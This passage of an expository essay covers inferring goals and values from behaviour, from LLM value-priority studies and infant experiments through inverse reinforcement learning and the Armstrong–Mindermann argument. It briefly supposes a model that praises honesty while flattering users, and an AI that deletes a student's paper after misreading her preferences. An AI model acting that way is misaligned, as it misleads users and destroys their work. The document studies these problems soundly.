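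A model may state one ranking of values and act on another, so *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) infers priorities from decisions about medical cases, each annotated with the values at stake: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Both doctors and models gave some of these values more weight than others, and the leading models differed considerably from one another. The decisions show which value usually takes priority, but a doctor who overrides patients' wishes out of impatience, and regrets it, would get the same score as one who does so on principle.

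Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for priorities in the internal activity of five models. Their method learns a pattern for each value and uses the difference between two patterns to predict which value will prevail, without labelled examples of that conflict. Its average scores were between 0.69 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse when both values were protective. In one model, altering the activity along these patterns shifted the trade-offs in the intended direction for all eight pairs of values tested, so the patterns probably affect the model's choices. But a smoker's craving also affects the smoker's choices, so influence alone doesn't make something a value in Watson's sense.

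The results also depend on the format of the test. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites research in which models' priorities shifted when they answered in their own words instead of picking from a list. If a model applies a standard only when answering multiple-choice questions, that standard is probably not a value.

To test for values in the philosophers' senses, researchers could show a model a record of its own trade-offs and ask whether it thinks they were right. A stable judgement that influenced its later behaviour would come close to Watson's definition. Keeping the same priorities after receiving new facts and reasoning about them at length would be some evidence of an informed preference. To test for Lewis's definition, researchers could let the model choose which tendencies further training should strengthen or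 remove, much as the doctor offered the smokers a pill. A model might choose to become less flattering while still flattering its users. But developers train models to speak well of honesty, so the choice would be more convincing if the model stuck to it when flattery would earn a better rating.

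## Inferring goals from actions

Most tests for values involve asking someone questions. Babies can't ask questions, so if they know what other people want, they must have worked it out from what people do. Psychologists have studied how babies do this, and AI researchers have written programs for the same task.

### What infants expect

In an experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998, infants watched a person reach for one of two toys, say, a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The person repeated the reach until the infants lost interest. Then the experimenter swapped the toys, and the person reached either to the same place, where the ball now was, or to the bear in its new place. According to *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023), 6- and 9-month-olds looked longer when the person reached for the ball. Psychologists treat longer looking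 as a sign of surprise, so the infants had apparently expected the person to keep reaching for the bear.

Swapping the toys separates the object from its location, as moving the cheese does for the mouse. Infants did not react this way when they couldn't recognise the moving thing as an agent, so the sight of something touching a new toy doesn't explain the result. Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things themselves, looked equally long at both reaches, which could mean that infants must learn to reach before they can understand reaching. However, the 2023 study argues that they can infer the goal of a reach without this experience.

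The person may also have reached for the bear because they dislike the ball. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that researchers have usually assumed that infants see such a reach as approaching one toy, not as avoiding the other. Swapping the toys can't tell us which explanation is right, because both toys are still there. Replacing the ball with a new toy could, because someone who wants the bear should still take it, while someone who was avoiding the ball may be just as happy with the new toy.

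György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues tested whether infants also expect agents to be efficient. Infants watched a small circle on a screen repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight to the large circle. The straight path was new to the infants, but 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer at the familiar jump. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) explains this with a *principle of rational action*, under which a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it in the circumstances, as jumping was when the rectangle was in the way.

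Researchers disagree about how much the infants understand. The original report, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), concluded that 12-month-olds can judge whether an agent's action is rational, an ability needed to treat the agent as having beliefs and desires. Three years later, Csibra and Gergely argued that infants may not be thinking about minds at all, because they could explain the jump using only the action, the obstacle and the place where the circle ends up. They illustrated the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of mind.

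Csibra and Gergely admit that their experiments can't rule out that infants attribute desires. They prefer the simpler account, that they don't, because they know of no other evidence that infants so young understand minds. They suggest testing autistic children, who often have difficulty with tasks that require attributing beliefs. If these children do well with the jumping circle, the two abilities are probably separate. The simpler account doesn't work when an agent is mistaken. If a circle jumps because it wrongly thinks the rectangle is still there, an observer can make sense of the jump only by attributing that belief to it.

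Researchers also disagree about what makes infants look for a goal. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes proposals that infants rely on cues in how a thing moves. For example, a circle that starts moving by itself may look alive. But Csibra and Gergely got the same result after removing all such cues from their animations. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that infants don't see a goal in a reach by something they can't recognise as an agent. One possible explanation is that an object that adjusts its path to an obstacle gives evidence of having a goal, whereas one that moves straight to a toy gives very little.

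### Working backwards from a plan

By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2016), children work out what people believe and want by assuming that they have planned their actions to get the most benefit for the least cost. We can turn this kind of reasoning into a calculation. If we know how a system would act for each goal it might have, Bayes' rule tells us how likely each goal is, given what the system did:

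$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal}).$$

Psychologists call this *inverse planning*, because planning goes from a goal to actions and this goes the other way.

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on the left and water on the right, and 80 per cent of the time it picks the side it prefers. Before watching it, we think it equally likely to prefer either one. In four trials it turns left three times and then right. If it prefers cheese, the probability of these turns is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.1024. If it prefers water, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.0064. The first number is 16 times the second, so the odds that the mouse prefers cheese rise from even to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent.

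That figure depends on our assumptions. If the mouse had just eaten a lot of cheese, we might have started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of water, and the same four turns would make us only 64 per cent confident in cheese. If we started from equal odds but the mouse picked its preferred side only 60 per cent of the time, we would reach 69 per cent. We also left out the possibility that the mouse has a habit of turning left 80 per cent of the time. If we include that explanation and start with all three equally likely, cheese and habit both end up at 48.5 per cent, and they will stay equally likely however many more turns we observe at this fork.

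In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether adults' judgements follow this kind of calculation. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. They built a model of goal inference for each explanation. All three assume the agent is noisily rational and prefers to take fewer steps. The first allows only one fixed goal, the second allows the goal to change, and the third allows a sub-goal along the way. A fourth, much simpler model assumes the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards.

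In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of "aliens" moving around a grid with a wall and three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each goal. Sometimes the wall had a gap. If an alien walked round the wall when the gap offered a quicker way to goal B, participants rated B less likely than when the wall was solid, which shows they were taking into account a route the alien hadn't used.

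In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw between one and four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, with 1 being perfect.

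| Model | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible sub-goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model fits very well each time, but it isn't always the same one, which Baker and colleagues call a puzzle. People seem to consider different kinds of goal for different questions, and the models don't explain how they choose. In the first experiment, the simplest model does almost as well as the best one, and a few animations account for most of the difference. The scores are for average answers, so they don't show that any single participant reasoned the way the models describe.

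The third experiment raises a general problem with inferring sub-goals. An observer can explain every wiggle in a path by adding another sub-goal, so more complicated goals always fit better. Bayes' rule limits this by giving each complicated goal a lower probability to begin with. Suppose an alien is as likely as not to have a sub-goal, which is equally likely to be any of the grid's 136 squares. The odds that a particular square is its sub-goal, against its having none, start at 1 to 136. If a detour through that square is 12 times as likely with the sub-goal as without it, one detour leaves the odds well below even, two bring them to about even, and three raise them to almost 13 to 1 in favour. The participants also became more confident of a sub-goal as they saw the alien pass through the same square from different starting points.

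The experimenters told participants that the aliens were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, that they were heading for marked goals. Infants watching a circle get no such information. An earlier version of the model, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), accounts for several kinds of inference that infants make, but only qualitatively.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

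Inverse planning usually starts from a list of possible goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead allows any state to have any amount of reward, and searches for rewards that would explain the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows the environment and the system's policy, assumes the policy is the best one for the system's reward function, and tries to find that function.

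Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive. If the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward is worth 90 per cent as much for each step of delay. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the observed policy from then on. A reward function fits the policy $\pi$ if no single departure from it would do better:

$$Q(s, \pi(s)) \geq Q(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

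Suppose a mouse can be in only two places, a nest and a feeder, and at each step it either stays or moves to the other. Its reward for each step depends only on where it ends up. If it always goes to the feeder and stays there, the condition requires only that the feeder's reward be at least as large as the nest's. Rewards of 1 for the feeder and 0 for the nest satisfy this, and so do 200 and 199.

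A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any policy in any environment. If a mouse gets no reward anywhere, for example, staying at the feeder is as good as anything else it could do. Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing among reward functions. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they penalised large rewards in a way that favours functions that are zero in all but a few states. This rule gives simple answers, but they may be wrong if the mouse likes many places.

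Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by assuming noisily rational choice between whole paths:

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{\exp(\text{reward of path})}{\text{sum of the same exponential over all paths}}.$$

A reward of zero everywhere predicts that the system takes every path equally often, so it no longer fits a system that clearly favours some paths.

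They tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using records of more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 numbers, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. A route's reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a weight. The method adjusts the weights until the routes it predicts match the drivers' routes in average mileage on each type of road and average number of turns. Many patterns of driving would match these averages, and the method picks the most random one, as the goal-directedness measure MEG does.

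On 7,403 trips set aside for testing, the predicted route shared an average of 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72 per cent, and the other methods gave 75 to 78 per cent. Each driver's destination was already known, so the method was used to infer only what drivers liked about routes.

Noisy rationality can also apply to single turns instead of whole routes, and this affects what an observer infers. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two places. At the first junction, a driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. Drivers who choose between whole routes should take each one a third of the time, while drivers who choose turn by turn should take route 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If an observer sees drivers take route 3 half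 the time and assumes they choose between whole routes, the observer would conclude that they prefer route 3. An observer who assumes they choose turn by turn would conclude that they have no favourite.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even an observer who knows exactly how a system turns rewards into actions can't always identify its reward function. Some of the reward functions that fit its behavior differ only in scale. If we double all of a mouse's rewards, for example, its best policy stays the same. We can predict what the mouse will do without knowing the scale, but the scale matters to anyone who has to weigh one mouse's wants against another's.

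Adding the same amount to every reward also leaves the best behavior unchanged, as long as the task never ends. If the task ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, the addition can change which behavior is best. A mouse that gets −1 for every step should hurry to the cheese, but if we add 2 to each step's reward, it gets +1 for every step and may do better by taking longer.

Another difference, *potential shaping*, is harder to spot. We give each state a number, its potential, and add a bonus to each move that depends on the potentials at the start and end of it:

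$$R_2(s, s') = R_1(s, s') + \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential, $s$ is the state before the move and $s'$ the state after it. Suppose the mouse with a nest and a feeder originally gets 1 for each step that ends at the feeder. We set the potential at 0 for the nest and 20 for the feeder, with $\gamma$ at 0.9.

| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
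| Stay in the nest | 0 | 0 |
| Go from nest to feeder | 1 | 19 |
| Stay at the feeder | 1 | −1 |
| Go from feeder to nest | 0 | −20 |

The second reward function ranks the mouse's plans the same way as the first, although it seems to describe a very different mouse, one that loves arriving at the feeder, mildly dislikes being there and hates leaving. The bonuses cancel out. If the mouse goes to the feeder and stays, the original rewards add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. The new ones add up to 19 − 0.9 − 0.81 and so on, which also comes to 10. If it goes to the feeder and straight back to the nest for good, it gets 1 in total under either function. If it starts at the feeder, every plan is worth 20 less under the new rewards, so the best plan is still the best. The gaps between plans are also the same, so a noisily rational mouse would make the same mistakes equally often.

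Ng and colleagues wanted to give a learning program extra rewards as hints without changing which policies are best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), they proved that potential-based shaping does this in any environment. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment.

Shaping can still change which action is best if the discount factor changes. If both mice become more patient, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, the mouse with the original rewards should still go to the feeder, where it would collect a total of 100. The mouse with the shaped rewards should stay in the nest, because going to the feeder and staying there would now be worth 19 − 99 = −80.

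A third kind of difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose pressing a lever delivers cheese half the time. One mouse gets a reward of 2 when cheese comes and 0 when it doesn't. Another gets 1 either way, perhaps because it likes pressing the lever. Both get 1 per press on average, so both will ignore the lever if they can have something worth 1.5 instead. But if we change the lever so that cheese always comes, the first mouse will start pressing it and the second won't.

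Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this list is complete for an observer who knows how the reward function ranks all policies. In a given environment, two reward functions produce the same ranking exactly when we can turn one into the other by rescaling, by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. (Adding a constant is a special case of shaping.) An observer who knows only which policies are best can infer less. For example, a mouse that always chooses cheese over water doesn't reveal whether water is nearly as good or far worse. A mouse that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, since it should choose water more often if the two are close in value.

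Skalse and Abate conclude that, for the usual behavioural models, none of this ambiguity causes trouble if we use the inferred reward in the environment where we inferred it. They also show that the reward isn't guaranteed to work anywhere else. The taxi drivers' weights could therefore predict their routes well in Pittsburgh and fail in a city with different roads, even if the drivers chose as the method assumes.

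### Choosing what to observe

Observers can reduce the ambiguity by watching the same system in several environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* gives a general account of why this helps, treating it as one case of combining different sources of information about a reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) also lets the observer choose the environments, as a psychologist chooses the layout of a maze.

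Amin and Singh assume that the mouse always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the place it reaches. The second assumption rules out a mouse that loves arriving at the feeder and hates leaving, so it removes most of the ambiguity from potential shaping. No experiment can determine the reward's scale or starting point, which are as arbitrary here as they were in the holiday example. They prove that an experimenter who can build any maze can recover everything else from a small number of mazes that grows only logarithmically.

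The holiday gamble helps to explain why so few mazes are enough. Suppose we know a mouse's favourite and least favourite places, and give them values of 1 and 0. To measure the value of a third place, we build a maze with a fork. One arm leads to the third place, and the other has a trapdoor that drops the mouse in its favourite or least favourite place with equal probability. The mouse then stays wherever it ends up. If it chooses the third place, that place is worth at least 0.5, and the next maze can make the favourite place more likely. Each maze halves the range of possible values, so seven mazes narrow the range to less than 0.01.

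Real experimenters have fewer mazes to choose from. Amin and Singh show that they can come close to the best possible plan by always picking the maze that would reveal the most next. But no series of mazes can rule out that an optimal mouse wants nothing, because a reward of zero everywhere always fits its behaviour. A method that always recognised an indifferent mouse would have to misjudge some mouse that does care and behaves in the same way. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right rewards only when the mouse isn't indifferent. They also assume that the mouse understands each maze. A mouse that doesn't know about the trapdoor may choose the arm with the trapdoor for reasons unrelated to what is underneath.

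## Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

Suppose Ruth and Ben watch a mouse turn left towards cheese three times and right towards water once. Ruth assumes that the mouse picks the side it prefers 80 per cent of the time, and calculates a 94 per cent probability that it prefers cheese. Ben assumes that it picks the side it prefers only 20 per cent of the time. This swaps the two probabilities in Ruth's calculation, so he concludes from the same turns that the probability is only 6 per cent.

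Watching the mouse for longer doesn't settle the disagreement. If it keeps turning left three times in four, Ruth becomes more certain that it wants the cheese, and Ben becomes more certain that it wants the water. Swapping the cheese and the water doesn't settle it either, because Ruth and Ben predict the same turns. If the mouse follows the cheese to the right, Ruth will say that it is still going after what it wants, and Ben will say that it is still avoiding what it wants.

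Rescaling and potential shaping leave an observer unsure of the rewards even when she knows how a system turns rewards into actions. The problem here goes further, because Ruth and Ben disagree about how it does so.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how far this problem extends. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy. They then imagine an observer who already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. Such an observer has nothing more to learn from watching. The argument runs as follows:

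1. Any policy fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.
2. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.
3. When several explanations fit equally well, people usually take the simplest. But some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation that fits.
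4. It is also about as simple to say that the person wants the opposite of what she really wants, and always gets it wrong, as to tell the truth about her.
5. An observer with only behaviour and a taste for simplicity therefore can't work out what she wants.

The third premise needs a measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They give three absurd planner–reward pairs that fit any policy. For the mouse, these are:

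| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | It follows its policy regardless |
| To do whatever its policy says, at each moment | It does what it wants most at that moment |
| To avoid doing whatever its policy says | It does what it wants least at that moment |

Any pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce the policy, because running the planner on the reward function does so. And anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into one of the absurd pairs by adding a few lines. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program, then

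$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \leq K(\text{any pair that fits}) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra lines. If the right pair takes a million lines and $c$ is ten, no absurd pair needs more than 1,000,010. It may need far fewer, if there is a shorter way to reproduce the policy than through the person's real wants.

The fourth premise describes Ben. We get from Ruth's explanation to Ben's by multiplying every reward by −1 and having the planner look for the lowest total instead of the highest. These changes add almost nothing to the program.

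Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated, as some people have suggested, doesn't rule out the absurd pairs, because they can be mixed to meet this requirement. A mixed pair could describe the mouse as wanting nothing in half of the maze and wanting to follow its policy in the other half. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either, because suitably written versions of the absurd pairs run almost as fast as the policy itself.

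### What a wrong answer could cost

The usual measure of the cost is *regret*, which is how much worse a helper does, by the true reward function, than the best possible helper would have done. In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a bound on regret for learners that see a corrupted version of their reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it here. Whatever policy $\pi$ the helper follows,

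$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

There is always some reward function for which the helper's regret is at least half the largest regret any helper could have.

Suppose a keeper can give the mouse either cheese or water, and each is worth somewhere between −1 and 1 to it. The keeper's regret is the difference between the value of the better option and the value of the one given, so it can be as high as 2. A keeper who always gives cheese risks a regret of 2. A keeper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no other rule guarantees less. A keeper who has watched the mouse for years, but assumes nothing about its planner (the process that turns its goals into actions), can't guarantee a lower regret than a keeper who has never seen it.

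The bound is a worst case, so a keeper who thinks it very unlikely that mice run away from what they want can expect to do much better. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, thought that the bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' result, and that the argument about simplicity was the new and important part.

The ambiguity also applies to manipulation. If an advertisement gets someone to buy a product, she wanted it according to one planner–reward pair, while according to another the advertisement overrode what she wanted. Both pairs fit everything she does before and after seeing the advertisement.

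### Replies to the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which "0" stands for the right planner and reward function and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their conclusion is false in such a language. They defend it only for "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as adding a minus sign are short, and they admit that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. But designing a special language would not help an observer find the right pair, because she would have to know the pair already to design a language that favours it.

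The absurd pairs may not be simpler than the right one, since the inequality shows only that they are not much longer. If a brain does work by running a planner on a reward function, the shortest program for its behaviour might do the same, and the right pair would then be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the absurd pairs are simpler. They argue that the right pair would have to describe every human bias in detail, such as why seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. The same NIPS reviewer at first found their assumption unjustified but later found their explanation convincing.

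The conjecture still seems open. It depends on whether the right pair takes a longer program than the behaviour, and a detailed list of biases makes both more complicated. Even if the critic is right, simplicity gives us little reason to choose between Ruth and Ben, because a program that looks for the lowest number need not be longer than one that looks for the highest.

Another objection is that the same argument would count against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and a starting state. They could instead treat a list of everything that happens as the only law, yet preferring simple theories has served them well. But the two cases differ in what we need from an explanation. All the planner–reward pairs predict behaviour perfectly, so any of them will do for prediction, but someone who wants to help the agent has to know which part of the explanation is the reward.

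People judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour that did not come from observation. But in one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which answers to Maurice Allais's gambles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions are probably enough to show that Ben is wrong about the mouse, but they may not settle whether a cautious investor is timid or wise.

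Finally, an observer might use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as though his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that she will probably lose. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could see the procedure she uses to decide, we could tell whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

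They accept that such evidence could settle the matter, as long as we know what each part of the procedure stands for. The parts are labelled in their example, but the parts of a brain are not. The theorem still applies if we ask Alice what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour, and a planner can produce lies as well as bets.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even if we knew that a system was competent, always chose what it thought best and had a goal we could write down, we might still be unable to predict what it would do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible.

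There are five equally common types of patient, which the AI cannot tell apart. Blood pressure is at one of two levels, 0 or 1, and affects recovery. From long experience, the AI knows exactly how often treatments A and B each work at each level. Doctors then start using the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. The table gives two sets of beliefs the AI might have about these new patients. Each cell shows whether a patient recovers with A and with B.

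| Type of patient | Usual level | In training (A / B) | Level fixed at 1, first set of beliefs (A / B) | Level fixed at 1, second set of beliefs (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | 0 | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| Recoveries out of 5 | | 2 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 4 / 2 |

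Both sets of beliefs fit everything that happened in training, but an AI with the first set will give the new patients B and an AI with the second will give them A. The beliefs differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen at level 1.

From the training data, we can work out that B cures one more patient than A among types 1 and 4. Among the other three types, B could cure anywhere from three fewer patients to three more. Overall, the AI might believe that B cures between two fewer and four more patients than A in every five, a gap in cure rate of between −0.4 and 0.8. Since this range includes zero, we can't rule out either treatment.

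Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision in the new setting if and only if some other decision would beat it under every set of beliefs that fits the observations. Otherwise, some set of beliefs fits the observations equally well and would lead the AI to choose that decision. Observers can rule out more decisions when the new setting resembles situations that were common in training. For example, if four of the five types had usually been at level 1, and B had cured two more of those four than A, then B would be ahead by at least one patient in five whatever the AI believed about the remaining type.

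The example makes generous assumptions about the AI. Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when the observer assumes less:

| What the observer assumes | Most that B could trail A | Most that A could trail B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about its training are exactly right | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Those beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| The AI has its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the official one is | 0.64 | 0.82 |

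If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's own measure relates to the official one, both limits rise to 1, and she has learned nothing about what the AI will do from watching it. The same happens if she tells the AI that something about blood pressure has changed without saying what. Watching the AI in several settings narrows the range, as does knowing more about what causes what.

These limits are on what an observer can know for certain. She may still have good reasons to think one set of beliefs more likely, for instance because similar drugs have had similar effects, but she can't get those reasons from the AI's record alone. Behaviour also can't settle some moral questions about the AI. Bellot and colleagues show that it can never establish whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

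### Errors in the behavioural model

In practice, researchers don't know the planner, so they assume one, usually noisy rationality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, accept that no such assumption will match people exactly and examine how much a small mismatch matters. They measure the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They find that a very small error in the behavioural model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

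One such error is to misjudge how patient a system is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that nearly all behavioural models are vulnerable to it. In the earlier example of the mouse with a nest and a feeder, shaped rewards could fit the mouse's behaviour at one discount factor and give the wrong advice at another. An error of 0.01 can be enough. If we think the discount factor is 0.9, a reward function that gives 181 for arriving at the feeder and −19 for each further step there fits a mouse that goes there and stays. If the factor is really 0.91, the same function would keep the mouse in its nest. The proof shows that the inference is not guaranteed to work, but it does not show that it usually fails, because an observer who prefers simple reward functions would probably avoid this one.

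According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer who misjudges how noisily someone chooses gets only the scale of the rewards wrong. But if the person is slightly mistaken about the task, the inferred reward will reflect that mistake, however many more demonstrations the observer sees.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, harm attempts to infer a person's reward function from behaviour. The study used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer. In 20 small random environments, an observer used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible reward functions. When the observer treated a biased person as noisily rational, its inference could be worse than if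 it had ignored the behaviour.

In one example, a walker on a grid sees only a few steps ahead. She goes to a small reward nearby because she can't see the large one further off. An observer who thinks she can see both will conclude that she values the large reward barely more than the small one.

When the observer knew the bias, however, biased people's preferences were often easier to infer than rational people's. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify their preferences. Chan and colleagues also found that assuming the right kind of bias but the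 wrong strength was often much better than assuming noisy rationality. Ben's problem is therefore that he may be wrong about how the mouse is irrational.

### Learning a person's biases

An observer who doesn't know someone's biases could try to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She most likely underestimated the work. But an observer who assumes that she overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. An AI that believed this might delete the paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

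Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans her moves around a grid, then inferred her rewards from her behaviour. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that she plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows her rewards in some tasks, or that her choices are close to the best possible. When they assumed near-best choices, they first trained the network on a simulated person who chose perfectly, then adjusted it. They tested each method on 12 kinds of simulated people by acting on the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the possible true reward this earned.

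| How the observer treats the planner | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choices | 67% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns it, starting from perfect choices | 85–86% |
| Learns it from scratch | −4% to 3% |

Learning from scratch failed, as we would expect from the theorem. Yet when the simulated person chose perfectly, one from-scratch version predicted her moves in new grids correctly 72 per cent of the time, while no other method passed 64 per cent. A method can therefore predict someone's behaviour well and still be useless for working out what they want.

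For a person who chose perfectly, the successful methods, which used learned planners, earned about 87 per cent of the possible reward, while exact calculation with the right planner earned 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the networks lost more through imprecise planning than they gained by learning biases. Better networks could change that, but they would still need the assumptions.

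Developers face a version of this problem when they train chat assistants on people's judgements of answers. Earlier methods allowed for bias by setting a different rationality parameter for each kind of feedback or each person's level of expertise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats bias as depending on which answers a person is comparing, since a careful judge may be reliable about one pair but not another.

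### Assumptions and interventions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an observer who already knows what a person would do in every experiment but still cannot identify the person's goal. An experiment can therefore help identify a goal only if the observer also assumes something about how the subject learns or plans.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem and offer a partial remedy. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses among several news sites and learns from whether each article seems good or bad. An observer sees which site she opens but not the articles. Half of one site's articles are good, but she mistakes 40 per cent of the bad ones for good, so 70 per cent seem good to her. If she misjudges articles on the other sites in the same way, she will behave exactly like an unbiased reader whose sites really are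 as good as hers seem. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can never tell these two readers apart.

A reader with confirmation bias discounts bad articles from a site she already trusts, so she may stay with a poor site forever. Nobody has settled whether observation alone could reveal this bias, but an intervention can. If the observer has the site show only bad articles for a while, an unbiased reader will leave, while one with confirmation bias will probably stay. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of bad articles is enough if the reader initially trusts the site strongly. The test can fail to detect a fixed bias. For example, a reader who sometimes mistakes good articles for bad, but never bad for good, will leave just as an unbiased reader would. The proof also assumes that the observer knows how readers with and without confirmation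 bias learn, and the reader has to put up with the bad articles.

Changing the environment helps in a similar way if the observer has the right behavioural model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward inferred from environments where actions have different effects will also work in new environments, provided none of the observed environments has a table of effects that is a weighted combination of the others'. This holds even if the observer can't identify the reward completely. Changing the environment would not help Ruth and Ben, who disagree about the behavioural model itself.

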